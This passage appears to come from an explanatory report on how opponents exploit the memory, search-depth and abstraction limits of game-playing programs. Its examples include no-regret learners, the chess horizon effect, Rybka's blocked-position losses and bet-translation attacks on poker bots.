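The complexity result still holds for a player who remembers *k* steps if each possible history of *k* observations is treated as a single observation. But the number of histories grows quickly with *k*. With ten kinds of marker, there are ten histories of one step and 1,000 of three.

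Their tests used a 10×10 grid and an old robot with no memory. The solver took 159 seconds with four kinds of marker and 602 seconds with nine, and found no solution with ten. The limit on the number of rounds was the square of the number of markers, and the method worked only when that limit was below 100. If the same pattern held for a robot with four markers and a memory of two steps, the limit would rise from 16 rounds to 256. A little memory may therefore protect a player quite well by making this attacker's plan too hard to compute.

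In this work, the old robot doesn't try to stop the new one, and the new one sees everything. The attacker takes minutes to make a plan, but carrying it out takes almost no computation, and anyone with the same warehouse could reuse the plan.

### Learners that assume an opponent without memory

Many programs learn from experience which action scores best instead of playing a fixed strategy. A common measure of their success is regret, which is how much more the learner would have scored by always playing the best single action. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero.

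The usual definition of regret holds the opponent's moves fixed when calculating what a different action would have earned. This makes sense if the opponent doesn't react to the learner, but it can be badly wrong if the opponent remembers what the learner did.

Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and defects every time. It gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 103. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times. No single action repeated every round would have earned more against those moves, so the learner's regret is zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300.

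Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure called policy regret that takes such reactions into account. Let *u_t*(*a*₁, …, *a_t*) be the learner's payoff in round *t*, given all its actions so far. For a learner who played *a*₁, …, *a_T*, the two measures are:

- ordinary regret: max over *a* of Σ *u_t*(*a*₁, …, *a_(t−1)*, *a*) − Σ *u_t*(*a*₁, …, *a_t*)
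- policy regret: max over *a* of Σ *u_t*(*a*, …, *a*) − Σ *u_t*(*a*₁, …, *a_t*)

In the example, policy regret is 300 − 103 = 197.

A learner can keep policy regret low if the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds. It has to repeat each action for a block of rounds before judging it, so that the result includes the opponent's reaction. Against tit-for-tat, a block of 20 cooperations earns nearly 3 points a round and a block of 20 defections earns little more than 1, so the learner finds that cooperation scores higher.

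Arora and colleagues' method learns more slowly than standard methods. Its policy regret is of order *T*^(2/3), while their ordinary regret is of order *T*^(1/2). Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret per round to 0.01 takes a million rounds instead of 10,000.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory. An opponent may punish a particular first move forever, and the learner cannot know in advance which move to avoid. Such an opponent can be very simple, since an automaton that defects forever after the learner defects once needs only two states.

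A strategist can also lead a learner into bad choices while the learner's ordinary regret stays low. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies "mean-based" learners, which nearly always choose the action with the best average payoff so far. The following game is modelled on one of the paper's examples. The strategist chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and each cell lists the strategist's payoff first.

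| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist wants the learner to choose Right while it plays Down, but it can't get this by announcing a fixed plan. If it always plays Down, the learner's best reply is Middle. To make Right a best reply, the strategist has to play Up at least half the time, and its average payoff is then at most zero.

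But the strategist can do much better by playing Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000. During the first half, the learner settles on Left and earns 100 points in total, while Middle would have lost 1,000. When the strategist switches to Down, Left loses a point a round. After 100 rounds its total falls to zero, and the learner switches to Right, which is also at zero. Middle would now earn a point a round, but its total takes the whole second half to recover from −1,000. The learner therefore plays Right for about 900 rounds, and the strategist earns about 1,800 points, an average of 0.9 per round over all 2,000 rounds.

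The learner ends with a total of zero, and no single column would have earned more, so its regret is also zero. The strategist only had to follow a fixed schedule, which took less computation than the learner used. The attack works because the learner stores only one total for each action from past play, and the strategist made those totals misleading.

Deng and colleagues show that a strategist can't beat the best announced plan if the learner also has no swap regret. Swap regret is a stricter measure of how much more the learner could have earned by replacing each action it used with another in exactly those rounds. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner 900 more points, so its swap regret is large. A standard way to build a learner without swap regret is to run one copy of an ordinary learner for each available action, which takes more computation and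 generally more rounds of learning.

A shorter memory would also have helped. A learner that looked only at the last 100 rounds would have moved to Middle about 50 rounds after the strategist switched to Down. But against an opponent whose behaviour never changes, this learner makes more mistakes than one that uses all its experience.

### When having less memory is an advantage

A limited player can even gain from its limits, because its opponent cannot change how the limited player behaves. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both go straight, they crash and get 0 each.

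A one-state automaton that always goes straight is the simplest possible player. An opponent who knows this does best to swerve every time, which earns the opponent 1 point a round instead of 0 and gives the automaton 4. Threats and punishments have no effect on the automaton because it has no second state to move to. A more sophisticated player might give way after a few crashes, and an opponent who expected that would have a reason to cause them.

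Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, proved a general version of this. One player has to use a finite automaton, and the other is unlimited. They assume that every state of the automaton can be reached from every other, so no experiment does permanent damage. Whatever the automaton is, the unlimited player then does best by working out its design through trial and error and playing the best reply. The limited player can exploit this by choosing an automaton to which the best reply also benefits the limited player.

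The advantage disappears in zero-sum games, where the reply that is best for one player is worst for the other. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can hold any such automaton to the score it could guarantee without randomising. In matching pennies, the automaton loses almost every round in the long run.

Limits on memory can help both players when their interests agree. *Cooperation and bounded recall* considers repeated games in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. If each player attaches a small probability to the other following some fixed strategy with bounded recall, the repeated game has equilibria in which neither player randomises, and all of these give both players close to the best possible score.

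A capable player can try to gain the same advantage by binding itself to a simple rule. This requires the opponent to learn of the rule before choosing, which is easy when programs can read each other's source code. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races Problem* that this gives players a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully. A player who first works out what the other will do may discover that the other has already committed, and then has a reason to give way. Kokotajlo worries that advanced AI systems able to bind themselves could enter such a race. In chicken, if both players commit to going straight before learning of the other's commitment, they crash in every round and get nothing.

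## How can an opponent place a threat beyond the planner's search depth?

Even with enough time and memory, a planner has to stop searching at some depth, and its evaluation function is reliable there only if nothing important happens soon afterwards. An opponent can win by setting up a threat that takes effect just past that depth.

### The horizon effect

*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traced the horizon effect, the errors caused by limited search depth, to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search. Either may be sensible on its own. Counting pieces gives a fair estimate when no capture is coming, and a fixed depth would do no harm if the evaluation function accounted for upcoming captures.

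Suppose a chess program looks two turns ahead, where a turn is one move by each side. It scores a position by adding up piece values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It can take a stray pawn with its queen or leave the pawn alone.

| Choice | Score after two turns | Score after three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pawn | 0 | 0 |
| Take the pawn | +1 | −8 |

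By the end of the second turn, the queen has taken the pawn, and the opponent has moved a knight that attacks the queen and leaves it no safe square. On the third turn the knight takes the queen, and the score becomes 1 − 9 = −8. The program stops searching after the second turn, when the score is +1, so it takes the pawn.

An opponent who remembers this trap from an earlier game can use it without searching, whereas finding it by searching three turns ahead would mean out-computing the program.

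Searching one turn deeper doesn't solve the problem, because the program can then delay a loss past its new search depth. Suppose it now searches three turns and cannot save its queen, which will fall on the third turn for a score of −9. If it offers a rook with check, the opponent has to take the rook, which delays the loss of the queen until the fourth turn, outside the search. The program scores this line −5 instead of −9, so it gives up the rook.

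One turn later, the loss of the queen is within the search depth again, and the program scores the position at −14. It then offers a knight with check, which pushes the queen's loss back beyond the search depth, so the score appears to be only −8. When the program runs out of checks, it has lost a queen, a rook and a knight, worth 17 points in total, when it could have lost only the queen.

Programs of the 1970s made such errors in very simple positions. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* takes an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which black pawns are about to capture a white bishop. Any human player sees at once that the bishop is lost, but a program that looked only three half-moves (moves by one side) ahead could easily go wrong. In a 1992 encyclopedia article that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, Tony Marsland still listed delaying moves as an unresolved defect of chess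 programs.

### Searching further in unstable positions

The standard fix, quiescence search, keeps searching past the depth limit while there are captures or checks to play out. If the last move within the limit is a queen taking a protected knight, a simple material count gives +3. Quiescence search also plays the recapture and gets 3 − 9 = −6.

Quiescence search would still miss the loss of the queen in the table. After two turns it is the program's move, and quiescence search normally lets the side to move decline every capture and keep the current score, here +1, because players are rarely forced to capture. Detecting the loss requires checking that no quiet move saves the queen, and quiescence search doesn't examine quiet moves.

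Selective extensions add depth after particular kinds of move. If a check and the reply to it don't count towards the limit, offering the rook no longer hides the loss of the queen. The search returns −14 for that line and −9 for the alternative, so the program keeps its rook. However, a quiet threat that the opponent has to answer can delay the loss just as well as a check, and it still hides the loss from the search unless the programmer has written a rule for it.

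These repairs reduce the depth of the ordinary search only slightly. With 35 legal moves in each position, a program that spends half its positions on extensions loses about a fifth of a half-move of ordinary depth, or two-fifths with ideal alpha-beta pruning. The repaired program can therefore use the same amount of computation as before, as the test for an attack on a resource assumption requires. The harder part is choosing which moves to search more deeply.

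### Closed positions and the fifty-move rule

Human players learned to exploit the depth limit of chess programs. Short traps rarely worked because the programs' search found them, so slow plans were more effective, especially in crowded positions, where the larger number of available moves also made the search shallower. Without pruning, a program that can examine a billion positions searches almost six half-moves ahead when each side has 35 moves to choose from, and nine when each has ten.

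A well-documented case is a 2008 game on the Internet Chess Club, with three minutes per side, between the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and Rybka, the top engine of the time. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura invited Rybka to advance its pawns until they blocked the board. He then let Rybka win material by twice trading a rook for a bishop or knight, which is called an exchange sacrifice.

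Copeland doesn't give the engine's own score, but by the usual piece values the two sacrifices put Rybka about four pawns ahead. The lead was little help because rooks need open lines and there were none, so Rybka couldn't find a way through.

The fifty-move rule then turned a likely draw into a loss. It lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Engines score a draw as 0. If an engine rates its position at +4 and can restart the count by pushing a pawn that it will then lose, it prefers the resulting +3 to a draw. This choice is correct only if a three-pawn lead can win the game.

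The depth limit also affects when the engine reacts. A program that searches ten moves ahead first detects the draw after about forty quiet moves. Until then, moving its pieces back and forth appears to preserve its advantage.

To avoid the draw, Rybka broke the blockade with a pawn move that Copeland calls a serious error. It was also very short of time by then and missed a chance to set up a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break into. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops as a joke, and gave checkmate after 271 moves. Three minutes over 271 moves is less than 0.7 seconds per move, so the long blockade also used up the engine's clock.

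Another Rybka game gives clearer evidence, because the opposing operator predicted the error. Rybka played a match against the engine Zappa during the World Championship in Mexico, and *What a way to win* describes the fourth game, which Doggers watched from beside the board. Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw. Zappa had a fortress but no winning chances, yet its operator declined, telling Doggers that Rybka would soon give up a pawn to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule. Rybka did, and Zappa won the game and later the match, 5½ to 4½.

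Zappa's operator could make that decision without extra computation, knowing only how Rybka treated draws. If Rybka had scored blocked positions close to 0, it would have accepted the draw without searching any more positions. Both conditions therefore hold. One could fairly call the fault bad chess judgement rather than a false assumption about depth, but the two are hard to separate here. The evaluation function stands in for everything beyond the depth limit, and Rybka's function scored positions as if extra material would eventually win.

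Closing the position didn't reliably beat Rybka, even when the engine was current. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* reports that grandmaster Milov lost one of the two games played without a handicap and drew the other, with White in both. In one game that Rybka started a pawn down, the position closed early, and Milov slowly built up an attack while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late for counterplay.

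Engines then improved quickly. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* gives ratings of 3290 for the engine Stockfish 5 and about 3050 for the 2008 Rybka. Under the usual rating formula, a 240-point gap means the stronger side is expected to score about 80% of the points.

In a later match, Nakamura tried a similar plan against Stockfish with Rybka advising him. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* describes how he closed every line of attack and seemed to be waiting for the engine to weaken itself before the fifty-move limit. But on move 115 he opened the position himself because Rybka's analysis showed White preparing an attack. This left holes around his king, and he resigned on move 147.

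One game isn't enough to show that the trick had stopped working, especially since Nakamura abandoned the blockade before Stockfish did. But leading engines now search far deeper and use neural networks, which evaluate slow plans much better than a count of pieces does. A human who tried this today against a full-strength engine would almost certainly lose, although researchers have beaten much stronger programs at Go by steering them into positions they misjudge.

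### Committing to a plan against a short-sighted player

Chess players found these weaknesses by trial and error. Theorists have asked how well a player could do if it knew exactly how far ahead its opponent searches.

Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2012) point out in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* that depth-limited search assumes the opponent searches less deeply than the planner. A planner that looks two moves ahead has to predict its opponent's reply from a one-move search, because anything deeper would lie outside the planner's own tree. The planner therefore underestimates an opponent that also looks two moves ahead and may reply differently.

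Their example of two competing firms shows how much a difference in foresight can matter. The firms take turns choosing how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 1 minus the total output. A firm that considers only its immediate profit produces (1 − *q*)/2 when its rival produces *q*. If both firms do this, each settles at 1/3 and earns 0.111 per turn. If one of them also counts its profit after the rival's next move, their formulas lead that firm to produce 0.4 and earn 0.12, while the other produces 0.3 and earns 0.09.

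But a firm can gain this advantage without any search by committing to produce ½ forever. Its short-sighted rival then cuts production to ¼, and the firm earns 0.125 while the rival earns 0.0625.

Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, study such commitments in general. A rational player announces a strategy for the whole game. The limited player looks *k* moves ahead and trusts an evaluation function *h*. At each decision, the limited player picks an action *a* that maximises

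Σ P(*s*) Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *h*(*s*′).

Here *s* ranges over the positions the limited player might be in, since it may not see everything, and *s*′ ranges over the positions that can arise *k* moves later. The probabilities come from chance and the rational player's announced strategy. The limited player assumes it will make the best choices during those *k* moves, but it may choose differently later, when it can see further into the game.

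Several actions can have the same score under *h* but very different consequences after move *k*. The rational player's payoff therefore depends on how the limited player breaks ties. The limited player may follow a fixed rule, or it may break ties in favour of the rational player or against it. The table shows how hard it is to compute the best commitment in each case.

| What the limited player sees | Moves ahead | Ties | Best commitment |
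|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | Fixed rule, or against the rational player | Easy (polynomial time) |
| Everything | 1 | In the rational player's favour | Hard, even to guarantee more than 7/8 of the best payoff |
| Everything | 2 or more | Any | Hard |
| Only part of the position | 1 or more | Any | Hard |

"Hard" means NP-hard: no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

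The problem is easier when the rational player cannot change which actions the limited player rates highest. The rational player can then list those actions in advance and solve the much simpler game that remains. This doesn't work when the limited player looks two moves ahead, because its ratings then depend on what the rational player will do next.

Favourable ties make the problem harder because the two players then have to be coordinated across the whole game. Kroer and Sandholm's proof uses a game in which chance picks one clause of a logical formula and the limited player picks a variable in it. The rational player sees only the variable and sets it to true or false. Finding the best joint plan means making as many clauses true as possible, which is a well-known hard problem.

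The experiments used two tiny poker games. Kuhn poker has three cards and 55 positions in its game tree, and KJ has two kings, two jacks and 199 positions. The limited player looked one or two moves ahead and broke ties against the rational player. Kroer and Sandholm gave the limited player the correct equilibrium value of every position, then added increasing amounts of random noise.

In Kuhn poker, a rational first player could exploit an opponent who looked one move ahead even without noise, while an opponent who looked two moves ahead got the full value of the game. Both opponents lost more as noise increased. In KJ, looking only one move ahead was clearly worse when noise was low, but the two depths did about equally well when it was high. That result came from noise applied independently to every position, including final ones. With more realistic noise, where errors built up from later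 positions to earlier ones and final positions had none, depth made the most difference when the second player was rational. Extra depth therefore helps most when the values at the end of the search are reasonably accurate, and in some games searching deeper even leads to worse play.

These results provide little evidence about attacks on large planners. Most KJ problems took less than two seconds to solve, but a poker game with 1,935 positions was still unsolved after two hours. The rational player also has to know *h*. Kroer and Sandholm warn that if it has the wrong function, it may be exploited itself. They consider this less dangerous against simple opponents, such as passengers who dodge fares, than against someone who could set a trap.

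### Why hidden information makes a depth limit worse

The loss in Kuhn poker without noise is possible because the players hide information from each other. In chess, a program that knew the true value of every position could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show why hidden information matters with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player chooses scissors.

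The planner moves first but keeps its move secret, so the game fits into a tree. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against that mixture, rock earns −1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0. Paper and scissors also earn 0.

Suppose the planner searches only its own move and uses the equilibrium values after that. It finds a value of 0 for each of rock, paper and scissors. These values are correct, but they don't show why 40/40/20 is better than any other mixture. If the planner chooses scissors every time, the opponent can switch to rock and win 2 points a round.

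The values are 0 only while the opponent keeps playing 40/40/20. In chess, the opponent sees the planner's move and replies to it. In a game with hidden moves, the opponent's best reply depends on how often the planner chooses each move, including the ones it didn't choose this time, and a single number for each position can't represent that.

### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown and colleagues' repair replaces the single number with several, one for each way that the opponent might play the rest of the game. At the depth limit, the search lets the opponent choose among these continuations. In the rock-paper-scissors example they are simply the opponent's three moves:

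| Planner's move | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The opponent has to choose the same continuation in every row because it can't see which row it is in. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the planner's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. To avoid losing on average against any column, the planner needs *p* ≥ 2*s*, 2*s* ≥ *r* and *r* ≥ *p*. These conditions hold together only if *r* = *p* = 2*s*, so the planner must play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

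Brown and colleagues prove that this works in any two-player zero-sum game if the search includes enough continuations and has accurate values for them. In a large game, a real program has to leave most continuations out, which gives an opponent a new assumption to exploit. If the table above had no scissors column, the planner would choose paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, for an expected gain of 0.4 points a round. An opponent who played scissors would then win 1.6 points a round.

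In poker, a few continuations are enough for strong play, partly because the opponent chooses among them separately in each situation it can distinguish. With ten continuations and 100 such situations, the search covers 10^100 combinations.

The program first computes a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and colleagues call a blueprint. It can obtain continuations by biasing the blueprint, for example by multiplying every probability of folding (giving up the hand) by ten. A blueprint that folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30% would then fold about 53%, call 32% and raise 16%. Alternatively, the program can solve the depth-limited game with the continuations found so far, compute a good reply to the solution, add that reply to the set and repeat.

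Brown and colleagues had an opponent open a shortened poker game with a bet size missing from the planner's simplified version of the game, then measured how much the opponent could win by playing the best response to the planner's strategy. The planner did worse with one value per position than if it had treated the bet as one of the sizes it knew, but with 16 values it did almost as well as if the simplified version had included the bet. Searching to the end of the game would have meant solving a problem about 10,000 times larger.

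They also built a full poker program, Modicum, and played it against two earlier competition winners. The table shows Modicum's winnings in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only, no search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
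| Search with several values | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Using several values instead of one turned a loss against Baby Tartanian8 into a small win. The improvement against Slumbot is less certain because the intervals overlap. Both opponents played from stored tables and did not try to exploit the depth limit, so these matches don't show how much a deliberate attacker could have won from the one-value version.

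Modicum needed 700 hours of processor time to prepare, compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8, and it played on an ordinary four-core computer. But the time to solve each search grows in proportion to the number of values per position, and the method depends on a good blueprint. Estimating the values by simulating the rest of the hand also takes a lot of computation in longer games. When Brown and colleagues used a small neural network to estimate them instead, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10.

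The poker program DeepStack instead uses an evaluation function that takes as input everything each player believes about the other's cards, and so accounts for how often the planner would have made each move. The function doesn't need a blueprint, but it has more than 2,000 inputs, compared with 34 for Modicum's network, and took over a million hours of processor time to train. The program also has to recalculate the values each time the strategy changes during a search. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) shows that both approaches fit into one theory and reports that depth-limited search works in several games besides poker.

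Kroer and Sandholm call the several-continuations method the key technique in Pluribus, the first program to beat top humans at no-limit poker with more than two players. The method has remained in use, for example in *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023).

### Exploiting mistakes beyond the limit

All of these methods protect a planner against a strong opponent, but they can miss easy wins against a weak one because they assume that the opponent will play well after the search stops. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) introduces a method called ABD to correct this.

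ABD needs a model of how the opponent plays. At the depth limit, the planner chooses among several continuations of its own. With probability *p*, the opponent continues as the model predicts, and otherwise it makes the worst choice for the planner. The value of *p* ranges from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which trusts it completely. Suppose a risky move wins against the predicted opponent but loses against a good one, while a safe move draws against both. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the risky move is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), so ABD prefers it only if *p* is above ½.

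One test used Battleships on a 2×2 grid, with one single-square ship per player. The opponent fired at random but always left the top-left corner until last, so the planner could win every game by hiding its ship there. An earlier method, CDBR, used its model of the opponent within its search but assumed perfect play afterwards. When it searched one or two of the opponent's moves ahead, its average score was 0.25, the same as in equilibrium. That corresponds to winning 62.5% of games. It found the corner only when it searched three of the opponent's moves ahead, while ABD found it at every depth and always won.

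Milec and colleagues also compared the two methods in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two betting rounds. They set *p* to 1 for both. The table shows average winnings.

| Opponent | CDBR | ABD |
|---|---|---|
| Checks or folds in round one, bets or calls in round two | 1 | 2.3 |
| The reverse | 5 | 5 |
| Like the first, but folds to bets in round two | 1 | 4.2 |
| Like the second, with a similar change | 3 | 5 |
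| 1,000 random strategies | 2.475 ± 0.016 | 2.536 ± 0.015 |

ABD gained most against opponents designed to make large mistakes in the second round, beyond the search limit. It gained only about 2.5% against random strategies, but that figure is probably a better guide to how it would do against opponents that weren't chosen to favor it.

The evidence that ABD stays safe when the opponent model is wrong is more mixed. In the small Battleships game, it matched the best possible trade-off between exploiting the predicted opponent and protecting itself from a better one. In Leduc, it generally came closer to the best possible trade-off than the earlier method did, but it couldn't find an unexploitable strategy at any setting. Milec and colleagues attribute this failure to the continuations they gave the planner. There were only two, one that always checks or folds and one that always bets or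 calls.

A larger set would help, but a complete one is infeasible even in modest games. For Battleships on a 5×5 board with two ships of two squares each, a complete set would contain about 10^25 strategies. In a test on a 5×5 board with larger ships, ABD used three continuations and estimated their values from simulated games. It again hid a ship in the corner that the opponent avoided. When the opponent had a 5% chance of firing there, ABD still chose correctly in 83 of 100 trials with one simulation per position, and in all 100 with five.

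## What happens when the opponent makes a move that the planner's simplified game leaves out?

Until about 2017, the strongest poker programs played mainly from a strategy computed before the match. The real game was too large to solve, so their designers solved a smaller one and hoped its solution would also work in the real game.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold, call (match the other player's bet) or raise by any number of chips, up to all of them (going all-in). *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) compares this game with the version in which the rules fix the bet sizes. The fixed version has about 10^14 decision points, and solving it took 11 terabytes of storage and over 900 years of processor time. Letting players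 choose their bet sizes raises the number of decision points above 10^160, more than any computer could store.

The smaller game, called an abstraction, merges similar hands and keeps only a few bet sizes. One program from 2009 sorted hands into 64 groups after the first three shared cards and allowed four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all-in. Much of this merging is harmless. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) points out that a player with $20,000 probably gains little by distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. But this approach implicitly assumes that real play will stay close to the smaller game, and the opponent, who can't control the cards, can still choose bets that the smaller game leaves out.

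### Reading an unfamiliar bet

Suppose the model contains only bets of half the pot and the full pot, and the opponent bets 80 chips into a pot of 100. The stored strategy has no reply to a bet of 80, so the program has to treat it as either 50 or 100. Early programs picked the closest size by ratio. Since 100/80 is smaller than 80/50, they always treated 80 as 100, and they treated a bet as 50 only if it was below about 71.

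In 2013, Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, proposed choosing at random instead, by a rule called the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Let *x* be the actual bet, and let *A* and *B* be the nearest smaller and larger bets in the model, all as fractions of the pot. The program reads *x* as *A* with probability

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)),

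and otherwise as *B*. For the bet of 80 this gives (0.2 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.8) = 1/3, so the program reads it as half the pot a third of the time and as the full pot two-thirds of the time.

Either reading gives the program the wrong pot size. If it reads 80 as 50 and calls, it plays a strategy for a pot of 200 chips when the actual pot is 260.

Suppose both players have 500 chips left after the call and the opponent bluffs by going all-in. In a simple model of bluffing, a player facing a bet of *b* into a pot of *P* should fold with probability *b*/(*P* + *b*), because bluffs then break even. Here the pot is 260, so the program should fold with probability 500/760, or 66%. But it treats the bluff as a bet of 530 into a pot of 200, so it folds 73% of the time. The bluffer wins 260 chips when the program folds and loses 500 when it calls with a better hand, for an average gain of about 52 chips.

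Random reading removes nearly all of this profit. Two-thirds of the time, the program works with a pot of 300 and folds only 62% of the time, which costs the bluffer 32 chips on average. Overall, the bluffer loses an average of about 4 chips per attempt. An opponent with an unbeatable hand would gain about 3 chips from the program's errors, compared with 21 if the program always read 80 as 100.

Ganzfried and Sandholm found the earlier rules highly exploitable and their own much less so. Their rule also did about as well as the earlier ones against programs from the 2012 poker competition, so the protection seems to have weakened ordinary play very little.

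### Winning without looking at the cards

One of the attackers in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) ignored its own cards. It called until three shared cards had appeared, then made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-sized. In the next round it made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. If the program bet first, the attacker folded.

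The players started each hand with $1,000 and compulsory bets of $1 and $2. After a call, the pot held $4 and each player had $998 left. The program treated bets below √(4 × 998), about $63, as pot-sized and larger bets as all-in. If the attacker bet $63 and the program called, the pot grew to $130, but the program chose its next moves as if the pot held $12. The threshold was now √(130 × 935), so a bet of $349 counted as all-in. The program then looked up its reply to a bet of $994 into a pot of $12, rather than $349 into $130. By the formula for bluffs, it would fold about 99% of the time, when the right figure was 73%.

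This attacker won $27.01 per hand. In the previous year's competition, the winner had beaten the runner-up by $0.22 per hand.

Schnizlein and colleagues then gave the program their own random rule for reading bets, similar to the later pseudo-harmonic one, and the same attacker lost $5.66 per hand. Both versions of the program used the same stored solution, and choosing between two readings takes almost no computation. The attack therefore meets both conditions for an attack on a resource assumption, because the attacker followed a fixed routine and correcting how the program read the bets removed the win.

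Another attacker played the program's own strategy but made the largest possible version of each bet with the best quarter of its hands and the smallest version with the rest. It won $5.42 per hand against the old rule and $1.50 against the random rule. The two rules performed almost the same against opponents that used unfamiliar bets without trying to exploit them.

Schnizlein and colleagues developed a method that could accurately estimate the program's rule within 100 hands, so an attacker doesn't need to know the rule in advance.

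### Two hands that Claudico folded

Similar errors hurt a much stronger program in a match against professionals. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes how Claudico, a program Ganzfried built with colleagues, lost to four specialists over 80,000 hands. Claudico used the pseudo-harmonic rule.

In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It had read an earlier raise as a smaller one, so it used a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. Claudico needed at least a 25% chance of winning to make calling worthwhile, and it had about a 33% chance against the human's pair of nines. If it had put in only 7,000, it would have needed about 32%.

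In another hand, a human made a raise slightly below the smallest one in the model. The rule had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in three-quarters of its chips. Randomizing how bets are interpreted protects a program on average, but it can still lead to a very large error in a single hand.

The two hands show that a better rule would not have been enough, though they can't show how much of the defeat came from misread bets. As Ganzfried explains, a model can include only a limited number of bet sizes if a computer is to solve it with the time and memory available, so some real bets will always be far from any size in the model. Some University of Alberta programs made bets they otherwise wouldn't have made, to try to bring the real pot back into line with the model.

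### When a more detailed model plays worse

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested whether adding bet sizes to the model improves the resulting strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck that is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The table shows how much the first player's strategy could lose per hand, in thousandths of a chip, when both players in the model had the same bet sizes available.

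| Bets in the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 255.4 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 |

The most detailed of these models produced the least exploitable strategy, but adding a pot-sized bet to the all-in model made its strategy far more exploitable. Distinguishing more hands could also make a strategy more exploitable. In a version with fixed bets, a model that didn't distinguish jacks from queens before the shared card appeared produced a less exploitable strategy than one that did.

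A small example from the paper shows how an extra option can do harm. The planner chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the numbers are the planner's winnings.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the model leaves out column d. If it also leaves out row A, the planner has to play B and wins at least 5. If the designer adds A to the model, the planner prefers it because 8 is more than 5. A real opponent then plays d, and the planner wins nothing. Adding A let the planner exploit a gap in the model that doesn't exist in the real game.

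Waugh and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the model includes everything the opponent can do. In Leduc, a planner that could only go all-in had an exploitability of 5.7 when its model included all of the opponent's bets, and 238.0 when the model also limited the opponent to going all-in. When the planner had every bet but the modelled opponent had only pot-sized and all-in bets, exploitability was 390.4. Planners therefore gain more from modelling all of the opponent's bets than from having many bets of their own. But including every opponent bet makes full-size poker too big to solve.

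In a later paper, *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, Kroer and Sandholm derive limits on the error that an abstraction can cause. They also note that these reversals don't occur in problems with a single decision-maker.

### How much an informed opponent could win

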